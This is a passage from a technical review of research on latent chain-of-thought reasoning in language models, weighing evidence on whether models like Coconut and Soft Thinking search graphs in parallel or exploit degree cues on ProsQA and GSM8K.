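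The two latent models resisted both cues, but this is only weak evidence about fine-tuned Coconut. Unlike Coconut, Cheng and Zhang's latent models started from random weights and had no written solutions in their training data.

Degree cues may not fully explain Coconut's accuracy. A GPT-2 trained only to answer directly gets the same questions, and its training also rewards using any cues in them. Yet Coconut scores about 20 points higher on ProsQA, even with its latent tokens removed. It must therefore have learned a better way to use the question, which could be a more effective combination of cues or an actual search.

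### Solving PrOntoQA without looking ahead

In an appendix, Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a rule that solves every PrOntoQA problem. A model following the rule starts from the individual, moves at each step to the child with the most children of its own, and stops at the concept that has the property in question. It can do this by counting words, because a concept with more children appears in more sentences.

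In their example, Max is a vumpus and a lorpus, and the question is whether he is "not wooden". Vumpus leads to two further concepts and lorpus to only one, so the rule picks vumpus. It then picks brimpus over lempus, grimpus over zumpus, shumpus over rompus and numpus over gorpus. In each of these four choices, the rejected concept leads to no further concept. Numpuses are not wooden according to the text, so the answer is "true".

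This rule still takes several steps, but the model never has to track two branches at once or backtrack from a dead end. The same example can be solved even faster. The only other concept with a relevant property is yumpus, which is wooden, and no sentence says that anything is a yumpus, so a model could rule out "wooden" without tracing any path from Max. One example does not show how often this works, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not test whether their models use the counting rule. But even a high score on PrOntoQA evidently cannot show that a model searches.

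### How layers can follow paths

The model could search while reading, rather than rely on surface cues. Researchers had studied this in ordinary transformers, without latent tokens, before most of the work on Coconut. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model from scratch to write out the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given leaf. The model got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

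Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer copies the source of each edge to the position of the edge's target, and copies the goal to the last position. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the node just reached and adds that edge's source. This climbs one level per layer, so six layers can climb five levels. To check this, they replaced the output of an attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that level. For paths of up to five edges, the model performed almost as well as before.

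On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas, and later joins them to the path from the goal. Replacing the contents of these positions had no effect for paths of up to four edges but a large effect for paths of more than five. When this is still not enough to find the path, the model favours children that are not leaves, so a single network can search on some problems and guess from surface cues on others.

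*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) described a faster method called path merging. Each node's position stores the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer combines this set with the set stored at a node on its outer boundary. In the example graph, r first stores a and b, b stores d, and d stores e. After one merge, r stores a, b, c and d, and b stores d and e. One more merge gives r the answer, e. On a longer chain, the reach would double with each layer, from one hop to two, four and then eight. This is a parallel search in a strong sense, because it starts from every node at once.

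Saparov and colleagues looked for this method in six-layer models they had trained from scratch to name the next node on the way to a goal. They changed individual attention weights to see which affected the answer, then altered the input to find what information those weights depended on. On 2,000 problems, they found path merging in the trained models but not in one with random weights. But many merges did not combine the largest sets available, so reach grew more slowly than the maximum. The models had more layers than they needed, and their training did not reward efficiency.

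These models could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. GPT-2 can't attend to later positions, but that doesn't necessarily prevent it from merging paths. Given "b is a d" and "d is an e" in either order, it can join the two edges when it reads the second sentence. But a chain of several edges in an awkward order may take extra layers.

More recent theory gives exact figures for how many hops a transformer can cover with a given number of layers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer with k layers (k ≥ 3) that writes out a depth-first search can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) hops before choosing each node. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two nodes are connected in any undirected graph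 with a diameter of up to 3^L. Each layer triples this distance because an attention head can match two nodes that share a neighbour, which covers two hops, and then copy the second node's neighbours, which adds a third.

| Layers | One level per layer, as in Brinkmann and colleagues | Look-ahead in Ma and Sojoudi | Diameter in Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 hops | 3 hops | 81 hops |
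| 6 | 5 hops | 9 hops | 729 hops |
| 12 | 11 hops | 513 hops | 531,441 hops |

ProsQA paths have three to six hops. Even the slowest method in the table needs only seven layers for six hops, and GPT-2 small has twelve. That leaves five layers for work these small models do not have to do, such as combining the tokens that make up an invented name. GPT-2 small is therefore deep enough to solve ProsQA in one pass.

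### Whether training finds such a search

Saparov and colleagues found that eight-layer models became less likely to learn to search as the graphs grew, and that adding parameters did not help. A model trained on simple random graphs did poorly on problems that required looking far ahead, because such problems were rare in its training data. Performance was almost perfect when the model was trained instead on "balanced" graphs, which make surface cues useless and include every look-ahead distance equally often.

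*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far ahead models can learn to look when they train only on final answers. The models were given star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre, and had to name the first node on the branch that ends at a given target. The branches all have the same shape, so a model can't use node degrees to pick the right one. Each model trained on paths of a single length, so it could not learn short paths first and build on them.

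An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch did better than chance on paths of up to three hops, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B did so on up to five. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven hops with worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Models trained on five hops could still do better than chance on up to eight. No model learned the task when trained directly on six or more, so the main difficulty was discovering the method.

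Training on written steps made the method much easier to learn. Xu and colleagues first taught the small transformer to write out its search, then gradually removed the steps using iCoT, which works like Coconut but adds no latent tokens. The transformer then solved six-hop problems perfectly in a single pass, at least with two branches. This result is probably the best available reason to think that fine-tuned Coconut searches inside its layers. It would also explain why gradual removal worked so well in Hao and colleagues' ProsQA experiments, with or without latent tokens. ProsQA also mixes path lengths, which should make a search easier to learn than it was in Xu and colleagues' answer-only experiments.

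Such a search might trace back from the target, though, and so might not look like the frontier of a breadth-first search. In Xu and colleagues' small transformer, attention concentrated on the path between the target and the centre, which suggests that the model traced it backwards. A star graph has only one way back from the target. ProsQA graphs have about 1.6 edges per node, so tracing back from a candidate would involve some branching, but possibly much less than searching forward from the root.

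### Tests that would separate cues from search

Existing results on fine-tuned Coconut fit both explanations. In Cui and colleagues' example, the model could be attending to the question either to count words or to follow the path. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' probe does not show how the model found its answer.

The simplest test would need no new training. It would remove the latent tokens and divide the ProsQA test problems into three groups, according to whether the correct candidate has fewer incoming edges than the wrong one, the same number, or more. If the model relies on this cue, its accuracy should be high in the first group and fall to about 50% or lower in the other two. Cheng and Zhang's matched pairs would provide a stricter test, because only the cue differs within each pair.

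A complementary test keeps the cues fixed and changes the answer. Suppose one chain runs r→b→d→e and another runs x→w→z→y, and the question asks whether r leads to e or y. Swapping the endpoints of each chain's last edge gives d→y and z→e. This changes the answer from e to y, but every node still has the same number of edges in and out. A model should therefore switch its answer if it follows the path from r, but not if it counts edges. Cheng and Zhang made pairs like this to study the latent tokens of their own models. Running the same pairs on fine-tuned Coconut without latent tokens would show whether it follows edges while reading.

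If it does, the next step would be to look for the search layer by layer. A researcher could take the hidden states at the sentence about b and d from one problem, insert them into its partner, and see at which layer this stops affecting the answer. If the model is searching, it should combine information about later edges in the path with information about earlier ones in a regular order. Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing to establish that Coconut's answer comes from the question, but they did not follow the path from one node to the next.

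Neither Cheng and Zhang nor the groups that removed Coconut's latent tokens report any of these tests on a fine-tuned Coconut model. It is still unclear whether such a model uses cues, searches inside its layers, or does some of both.

### What a dataset has to control

A dataset meant to test search in latent tokens must first remove degree cues, both at the candidates and at every fork on the way to them. Equalising only the candidates' degrees would still leave cues at the forks for models that choose one step at a time, as the chain-of-thought results show.

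Path length also has to suit the model's depth. If the layers can cover the whole path while reading, the model doesn't need latent tokens. But longer paths can teach a model to rely on surface cues, as Ye and colleagues showed with ordinary two-layer transformers. These were almost perfect on new random graphs of 20 nodes but failed almost completely on two separate chains of ten nodes each, even though nine hops are within the limit of 3². The training data had included graphs with paths too long for two layers to cover, and the only way to reduce the loss on those graphs was to guess that nodes with many edges are connected. When Ye and colleagues left such graphs out, the same kind of model handled the chains. Longer paths may therefore lead a model to either latent search or surface cues, which makes removing the cues even more important.

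Finally, the test set needs paths longer than any in training. Length alone isn't enough, because if the same generator produces the longer graphs, its cues may work on them too.

Cheng and Zhang built ProsQA-Ext with these aims. Its training problems have three to six hops, and its generalisation test problems have seven to twelve. The training graphs are new, but they follow ProsQA's statistics for graph size, path length and number of shortest paths, and they still contain the degree cues. To remove other cues, Cheng and Zhang only shuffled the sentences, names and candidate positions.

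The program generates the longer graphs differently. For a problem with H hops, it builds two separate paths of H edges each and adds 13 − H side nodes to each path. The first side node gets an edge from the path's root, and each of the others gets an edge from a node inside the path or from an earlier side node. The program then adds edges that lead only into side nodes, until the graph has 38 edges. The question is about the root of one path, and the candidates are the ends of both paths. Each candidate has exactly one incoming edge, which removes the candidate cue.

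In the longer problems, the candidates' in-degrees no longer help as they did in training, so a no-CoT model may fail either because the path is too long or because it has lost this cue. The latent models held up best on these problems, which is harder to explain by the cue.

The first-step cue, however, still seems to be present. All the extra edges lead into side nodes, so every node on the path after the root has just one incoming edge. Side nodes average two incoming edges in a seven-hop problem and seven in a twelve-hop problem, which has only two side nodes. A model could usually find the path by moving to the child with the fewest incoming edges, one node at a time. Success on the longest problems therefore shows that a model can follow a long path, but not that it keeps several branches open.

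## How many alternatives a latent state keeps open

A researcher can measure how many branches a latent state keeps open by stopping a model partway through a problem, letting it finish in words many times and counting the different endings. Cui and colleagues did this with a GPT-2 small they had trained with Coconut. They chose arithmetic problems from GSM8K over ProsQA because Coconut can answer ProsQA questions without its latent tokens, so varied answers there would be little evidence of what the tokens contain. The test also requires a model that writes out the remaining steps when it gets few latent tokens, so they used the version trained with the revised mix of stages.

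### A hundred endings from one latent state

The model does the first n steps in latent tokens, then writes the rest of the solution and the answer. It samples each written token at temperature 1, meaning in proportion to the model's probabilities. Cui and colleagues repeated this 100 times per problem from the same latent state and counted the distinct next steps and final answers. For comparison, they had a model write the first n steps instead of using latent tokens, always taking the most probable token, and sampled only after that. The table gives the average counts per problem.

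| Steps before sampling | Next steps, latent | Next steps, written | Final answers, latent | Final answers, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 | 3.68 | 28.35 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 20.38 | 3.31 | 25.50 | 6.59 |
| 3 | 20.00 | 2.73 | 21.82 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 17.22 | 2.01 | 17.74 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 15.84 | 1.27 | 15.84 | 1.37 |

Cui and colleagues also scored the answers in two ways. Pass@100 is the share of problems for which at least one of the 100 answers is correct. Under majority vote, a problem counts as solved if the most frequent answer is correct.

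| Steps before sampling | Pass@100, latent | Pass@100, written | Majority vote, latent | Majority vote, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.3% | 62.2% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 55.3% | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 48.3% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 70.4% | 45.9% | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| 5 | 69.1% | 44.1% | 39.4% | 43.6% |

They conclude that a latent state holds more options than written steps do, but that the model prunes these options as it goes. They argue that the number of candidates in a true breadth-first search would keep growing with each latent step, whereas here it rises slightly and then falls.

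### Whether the falling counts show pruning

The frontier of a breadth-first search can shrink even when the search discards nothing. In the small example graph with root r, it has two nodes at the first step, two at the second and one at the third. The set of all nodes reached so far, by contrast, grows until the search has covered every reachable node. Similarly, Shen and colleagues suggest that more than six latent tokens may not help on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, because most of its problems need no further steps.

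The last rows of the table also count something different from the first rows. After five latent steps, the model writes the answer next, so the figures for next steps and final answers are identical. After four, they are nearly the same. The drop from 20.00 to 15.84 is therefore between a count of intermediate steps and a count of answers. The count barely changes across the first three rows, where more of the next steps are still intermediate.

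The number of final answers would fall even without pruning. After one latent step, the model still has to write several steps, and the random choices in each can change the answer. After five latent steps, it samples only the answer. The written condition shows the same decline, from 9.32 to 1.37, for the same reason. The model may well prune candidates, but these counts can't establish that it does.

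### Search or uncertainty

It is also unclear whether the variety comes from a search. In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Only a few first calculations make sense, such as 16 − 3, 16 − 4 and 3 + 4. If a model produces 20 different next steps for a problem like this, most are probably errors or the same calculation in another form.

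Counting distinct endings gives a rare ending the same weight as a common one. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 80% and spreads the other 20% evenly over 40 wrong answers. A hundred samples would then contain about 17 distinct answers on average, slightly more than Cui and colleagues found after five latent steps. Their counts could therefore come from a model that gives many answers a substantial probability, from one that strongly favours a single answer and occasionally produces one of many wrong ones, or from anything in between.

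Results for other latent reasoning methods suggest that uncertainty plays a large part. Some of these methods cannot switch to written steps midway, so Cui and colleagues did all the reasoning in latent tokens and sampled only the answer.

| Method | Distinct answers, GPT-2 | Pass@100, GPT-2 | Majority vote, GPT-2 | Distinct answers, Llama | Pass@100, Llama | Majority vote, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
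| Revised Coconut | 15.84 | 69.1% | 39.4% | 10.00 | 59.0% | 40.2% |
| CODI | 12.96 | 70.4% | 42.2% | 6.39 | 73.8% | 55.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 13.57 | 69.6% | 43.2% | 7.46 | 72.9% | 55.5% |
| CoLaR | 3.21 | 23.3% | 18.4% | 7.63 | 33.2% | 25.7% |

CODI gives half as many distinct answers on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as on GPT-2, yet its Pass@100 is higher, meaning its answers include the correct one more often. If the number of distinct answers reflected the breadth of a useful search, halving it should have reduced Pass@100. A simpler explanation is that the stronger model is uncertain less often.

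Cui and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off in which close supervision of the latent tokens reduces reliance on shortcuts but leaves less room for alternatives. The evidence that it leaves less room comes mainly from CoLaR on GPT-2. CODI, which has weaker supervision, produces fewer distinct answers than CoLaR on Llama and fewer than SIM-CoT on both base models.

Sampling can also miss alternatives because it measures only the model's output. In Coconut and CODI models trained on arithmetic and everyday-knowledge questions, Li and colleagues found that the output can start to favour one answer before the latent states settle on it. A latent state might therefore still represent candidates that rarely appear among the sampled endings.

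### Why the extra answers do not win the vote

Variety alone can easily raise Pass@100. An answer with a probability of only 2% has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, but it will almost never win a majority vote. After five latent steps, the correct answer appears for 69.1% of problems and wins the vote for 39.4%, so for about 30% of problems the model can produce the correct answer but produces another answer more often.

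Cui and colleagues conjecture that the model lacks the capacity to keep many candidates and pick the right one at the same time. Alternatively, each latent step may make the state less precise. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes latent states as supporting exploration while accumulating noise from step to step. This fits the majority-vote figures, which fall by almost five points as latent steps replace written ones but hardly change in the written condition.

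The hand-built network in *Reasoning by Superposition* searches a graph and chooses its answer by comparing the nodes it has reached with the question's two candidates, only one of which matches. GSM8K questions do not list candidate answers, so a model with ten partial results has nothing to compare them with. A model's poor majority-vote result on arithmetic is therefore only weak evidence about what it could do on a graph.

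The written condition in these experiments also makes written reasoning look narrower than it is, because all 100 chains start with the same n steps, which the model chose by taking the most probable token each time. This is a fair way to compare one latent state with one written beginning, but a model that reasons in words can also start afresh on each attempt. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, with 512 answers per GSM8K problem sampled from GPT-2 models at a temperature of 0.7. Freely sampled written chains included the correct answer for 89.5% of problems, compared with 76.3% for CODI and 59.7% for Coconut. Written chains also did best on a single attempt (47.5%, against 37.9% and 32.5%).

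Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to Coconut and CODI computing one set of latent tokens per question and sampling every answer from it. Their own method learns from several correct written solutions and draws a new set of six latent tokens for each attempt, which raised coverage on GSM8K to 78.6%. But a control experiment weakens this explanation. When the same model reused one set of latent tokens for all 512 answers, average coverage fell only from 54.7% to 54.0% on three arithmetic benchmarks and from 39.8% to 38.5% on three harder ones. Most of the variety must therefore come from sampling the answer rather than from different lines of latent reasoning.

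### Feeding a mixture of words to an ordinary model

Coconut and CODI have to learn what to put in their latent tokens. *Soft Thinking* (2025) presents a method of the same name that needs no training and explicitly builds each latent token from several alternatives. As in CoT2, the next input is the average of the word embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next word. The method first drops the least likely words and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Soft Thinking* describes this as implicitly exploring several reasoning paths in parallel, and reports higher accuracy and shorter solutions on mathematics and programming problems.

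*SofT-GRPO* (2025) restates the argument for Soft Thinking. The ideal answer would take every possible chain of words into account, but there are too many to compute. Soft Thinking uses a linear approximation at each step to replace the sum over chains with a single chain of word mixtures. This works only if the model roughly meets the linearity condition that Gozeten and colleagues needed for their theorems on CoT2.

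In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested what a model does with such mixtures. They ran Soft Thinking on competition mathematics problems with the reasoning model QwQ-32B and collected nearly a million steps. At each step, they compared the model's next prediction after the mixture with its predictions after the top word alone and after the second word alone. The prediction after the mixture was almost the same as the one after the top word, but it often differed from the one after the second word by nearly the maximum possible amount.

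Part of this result is trivial if the top word already has nearly all the weight. Wu and colleagues therefore picked steps where the top two words led to clearly different continuations, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They projected the hidden states at every layer into words and measured the overlap with the results for each word alone. In the first two or three layers, the overlap with both words grew. In later layers, the overlap with the first word rose towards 100% while the overlap with the second fell. The model seems to begin processing both continuations but keeps only one, even when the weights are nearly balanced.

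Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with other measurements, mainly on QwQ-32B and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. They first compared Soft Thinking with ordinary written reasoning on the same problems. Every 50 tokens, they projected the hidden states at five layers into word probabilities and computed their entropy. If mixtures kept several options open, entropy should have stayed higher with Soft Thinking. But it was almost identical for both methods, high in the early and middle layers and close to zero in the last.

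Another test changed a single token within one solution, because the two solutions could differ in content. Every 50 tokens, it replaced the current mixture with the embedding of that mixture's top word and left all earlier mixtures in place. The hidden states hardly changed. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B.

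These high similarities alone do not show that the model discarded anything. The average entropy of the mixing weights in QwQ-32B was 0.18, which corresponds to two words weighted about 96 to 4, so replacing such a mixture with its top word changes very little. Where the weights were more even, the alternatives were often prepositions or punctuation marks, such as two kinds of bracket, rather than different ways to solve the problem.

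To remove this limitation, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal weight. In the middle layers of both models, the hidden states were still close to those for the top word alone. Equal weights don't show which word ranked first, so the model presumably infers this from the preceding text. QwQ-32B still solved 94.0% of MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, when each reasoning token was an equal mixture of three words, compared with 97.1% for ordinary text.

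### Accuracy with and without randomness

If Soft Thinking follows only the most probable word, it should perform like greedy decoding, which always writes that word. Wu and colleagues compared the two on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, using three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Greedy text | Sampled text | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
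|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6% | 78.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

Soft Thinking scored below sampled text on all three models, although the original work reported gains. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also did not reproduce an accuracy gain. In their test with QwQ-32B on MATH500, Soft Thinking scored 96.5% to 96.8%, slightly below ordinary text, though its solutions were up to 7% shorter.

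The last column adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities before the model forms the mixture, so that a less likely word sometimes gets the most weight. With this noise, all three models did slightly better than with sampled text. In Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, noisy mixtures were also more likely than ordinary text to solve a MATH500 problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. *SofT-GRPO* reports that reinforcement learning with noisy mixtures outperforms the same training with ordinary words.

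These gains are reasons to use mixtures, but they do not require parallel search. The noise sends different attempts down different paths, as sampling does in a written chain, and each attempt may still follow one path at a time. In Kim and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 on GSM8K, Soft Thinking without noise found the correct answer for 48.4% of problems in one attempt and 48.5% in 512, so any alternatives in its mixtures had disappeared by the time it answered. With noise, coverage rose to 81.6%, still below the 89.5% for written chains. The coverage advantage that Wu and colleagues found therefore does not hold for every model and dataset.

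### Whether pretraining makes models commit to one word

Both groups attribute the loss of alternatives to ordinary pretraining, in which every input position holds one word and the training objective rewards a high probability for the one word that comes next. Nothing in this setup trains a model to process two words in the same position. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues propose that the last layers instead learn to commit to a single word, and still do so when the input is a mixture of words.

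They tested this on Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model with saved copies from many points in its training. They mixed random words in equal proportions and measured the entropy at each layer. In the fully trained model, entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many words were in the mixture. In a copy with random weights, it stayed near its maximum. Across the saved copies, entropy at the last layer declined gradually during training.

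This experiment shows that pretraining, and not the network design alone, produces the drop. It is less clear whether the drop means a loss of alternatives. A network with random weights makes nearly uniform predictions for any input, even a single word, so its high entropy does not show that it has preserved the mixture. A trained model can also be confident about the next word while its hidden state still contains information about several possible paths. Wu and colleagues' test with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is better evidence because it tracks which word's continuation survives.

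If the hypothesis is right, it matters for Coconut too, because Coconut feeds back the hidden state from the last layer, by which point a pretrained model would already have committed. Fine-tuning does not seem to undo this. In the GPT-2 that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained with Coconut on ProsQA, entropy at the latent tokens was low in every layer, while at written steps it started high and fell by the eighth or ninth of the twelve layers. But we would also expect low entropy if the model had already computed the answer after reading the question, so the result does not show that pretraining is the cause.

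Wu and colleagues blame the transformer design as well as the training objective, and suggest new architectures or pretraining that predicts several words at once. But a two-layer transformer can provably search in superposition, so the design doesn't make it impossible. Next-word training may not be enough to prevent superposition either. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on written ProsQA solutions before switching to Coconut, and its latent tokens still gave noticeable probability to several possible next nodes. That network had learned from far less text than GPT-2, so longer pretraining could have a stronger effect.

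## Small models trained from scratch that do search

Small transformers trained from scratch can learn to search a graph with their latent tokens. Three groups have trained such models, most with two or four layers, on variants of ProsQA. In the shallow models, the latent tokens gave weight to several reachable nodes at once, and removing or replacing these tokens changed the answer. The most detailed experiment traced the search to a small circuit in a four-layer network, which still works on paths up to twice as long as any in training.

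### A two-layer model on symbolic graphs

*Reasoning by Superposition* proves that a two-layer transformer can search, then trains a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions and eight attention heads. The problems are ProsQA graphs with solutions of three or four hops. As in the proof, each node is a single token and each edge ends in a marker. At training stage i, the model produces i latent tokens and then has to output the i-th node of the written solution. If i is greater than the number of hops in the solution, the model produces one latent token per hop and then gives the answer.

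The model was almost perfect on the 419 test problems. A two-layer chain-of-thought model, trained on written solutions, and a two-layer model trained on answers alone each solved about 75%, while a twelve-layer chain-of-thought model solved 83%. But the written solutions contain only a shortest path, with no wrong turns or backtracking, so the chain-of-thought models had to pick the right node at every step. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well they would do if they learned to search in writing.

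Internally, the trained network resembles the hand-built one. In the first layer, each edge marker attends almost entirely to the source and target of its edge. In the second, the latent tokens attend mostly to edges that leave nodes the search has already reached. The upper half of the table gives the average attention per edge, summed over the eight heads. The lower half gives the average inner product between a latent token and the node embeddings, over three training runs. In the table, frontier nodes are a subset of the reached nodes, and solution nodes are the frontier nodes that lead to the answer.

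| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention to edges that leave** | | | | |
| Nodes not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Reached nodes | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier nodes | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Solution nodes | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |
| **Inner product with** | | | | |
| Nodes not yet reached | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reached nodes | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
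| Frontier nodes | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Solution nodes | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

The hand-built network gives every reached node the same weight, while the trained one gives more weight to the frontier and, within it, to the branch that leads to the answer. The frontier averages include the solution nodes, so the other branches must fall below those averages. If the frontier always had four nodes, one of them on the solution path, the other three would average 4.7 at the first step, 1.8 at the second, 0.7 at the third and about zero at the fourth. On that assumption, the model starts with something close to breadth-first search and has narrowed almost to one branch by the end.

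The preference for the solution branch could come from the training targets, which are always taken from the written solution. To test this, the researchers trained a variant whose target at stage i is a random node from the frontier. It also performed almost perfectly, and its latent tokens favoured the solution branch to a similar degree. Only the final answer distinguishes that branch from the others in this variant's training, so the preference must come at least partly from learning to answer. Differences in the number of edges at each node may help the model recognise the right branch early.

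### One step that the model reuses

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment but randomly shuffled the node labels in training and testing, so that the labels carried no information about the answer. The two-layer model scored 96.2%. They also tracked how much more the second layer attended to frontier edges than to other edges, using the difference in attention scores before the softmax.

During the first training stage, which lasted 150 epochs, this difference rose steadily until about epoch 125, then levelled off at about 60. The second stage added a second latent token, and the model learned the same preference for it in far fewer epochs. The preference also appeared at the third and fourth latent tokens, although training had not yet required more than two. The model had evidently learned a general step that it could reapply to its own output.

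The frontier was present in the latent tokens before the model could use it to choose between the candidates. When training reached the answer stage, accuracy rose quickly from near chance to a high level, and the attention patterns behind the answer settled within about five epochs. The way models made this choice varied with the settings and random seed. In some models, the answer marker reads the candidates from the reasoning marker, as in the proof. In others, it reads them directly, or the latent tokens read them first.

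### Removing the latent tokens

Attention and inner products show what the latent tokens contain, but not whether the answer depends on that content. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained similar models, all with 768 dimensions and eight heads, on the symbolic version of ProsQA, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. They tested the models with and without latent tokens.

| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
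|---|---|---|---|---|
| With latent tokens | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Without | 13.8% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

Every model lost more than 40 points, while fine-tuned GPT-2 loses almost nothing on ProsQA. But choosing at random between the two candidates would score about 50%, so a score of 13.8% almost certainly means that the model often output neither candidate.

Removing the latent tokens may change the kind of output the model produces as well as the information available to it. The model has learned to output the i-th node after i latent tokens and to answer only after one latent token per hop. An input with no latent tokens is unlike anything in its training, so it may output an intermediate node instead of an answer. In three further runs of the two-layer model, accuracy averaged 30.9% without latent tokens and stayed at 96.0% with them. Accuracy without latent tokens varied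 even more for the four-layer model, reaching 61.8% in one of three runs.

A forced choice between the two candidate answers would separate the two effects. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran this test on their fine-tuned models by removing the latent tokens and comparing the probabilities of the two candidates. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0 point in GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. If the two-layer model's accuracy fell to about 50% on the same test, that would show it depends on its latent tokens to tell the candidates apart. The low scores in the table suggest that it does but don't prove it.

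The probe results support the same reading. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues sorted the nodes into groups, as they had done for fine-tuned GPT-2. At the intermediate steps, the two-layer model gave the correct next node the largest share of the probability and its wrong neighbours a substantial share, whereas in GPT-2 the final answer had dominated from the start. A two-layer model that first learned to write out the solutions and then switched to latent tokens had similar results, but favoured the correct next node slightly more.

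### Depth, width and training time

Ma and Sojoudi proved that a one-layer transformer needs a representation whose size grows with the square of the number of nodes to write out a depth-first search on a dense graph, while a two-layer transformer needs a much smaller one. More layers also let a model follow more edges while it processes the question, so deeper latent models may learn to answer without using their latent tokens.

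Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got mixed results on this point. They conclude that models trained from scratch depend on latent tokens at every depth and that width matters more than depth for accuracy. Their main evidence on width comes from a second set of models, in which deeper models are narrower so that all have about 15 million parameters. The table compares these with models that keep the full width, averaged over three runs each.

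| Layers | 768 dimensions, with | 768 dimensions, without | Reduced width | Reduced width, with | Reduced width, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 30.9% | 768 (unchanged) | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 33.2% | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 83.4% | 67.9% | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 71.7% | 54.4% | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

Accuracy with latent tokens falls as the reduced-width models get deeper, and almost as much in the models that keep 768 dimensions. Halving the width of the eight-layer model lowered its accuracy by less than two points. The drop in this experiment therefore seems to come mainly from depth.

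Width matters in shallow models. With two layers, accuracy was 67.1% at 128 dimensions, 75.4% at 256 and 91.6% at 384. Adding layers didn't make up for a very narrow vector, since no model with 64 dimensions or fewer scored above 68.3% at any depth. The theoretical construction helps explain why, at least roughly. It has three compartments that each need one dimension per token, so a vocabulary of 40 takes 120 dimensions, plus the position code. Trained models needed two or three times as many to do well.

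Some of the deeper models may have trained badly. In a similar test by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy was 98.8% with two layers, 97.3% with four and 96.5% with eight, but only 67.4% with twelve. When they lengthened the first stage of training from 150 to 400 epochs and halved the learning rate, the twelve-layer model reached 99.6%. Their two-layer model was just as sensitive to training settings. Its accuracy fell to 62.1% when they halved the learning rate, and recovered to 97.0% when they also doubled the length of the first stage. At 384 dimensions it scored 62.0%, compared with 91.6% in Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' experiment. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that a network of a given size can't learn the task.

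High accuracy doesn't show that a deep model searches in its latent tokens. On three-hop problems, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the probabilities moved along the path in models with two and four layers. In models with eight and twelve layers, the final answer appeared early, without this progression. The deeper models' pattern resembles that of fine-tuned GPT-2, and it fits the three-run averages, in which the eight-layer model lost only 15.4 points without latent tokens. But it is hard to reconcile with the single runs, in which the eight- and twelve-layer models lost 42 and 57 points.

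Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that two-layer models search in parallel when trained from scratch, but consider it unclear whether deeper ones do. The evidence that four-layer models do is fairly good. Zhu and colleagues found that the first layer of a four-layer model copies nodes to the edge markers. From the second layer on, the hidden states resemble reached nodes more than unreached ones, and they resemble frontier nodes most. The evidence conflicts for models with eight or more layers.

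### What else differs from fine-tuned GPT-2

Dilgren and Wiegreffe see training from scratch as the key difference between the two-layer model and their own fine-tuned models. But the two-layer model also differs from the usual fine-tuned Coconut model in several other ways.

| | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Two-layer model from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Trained on ordinary text | Random |
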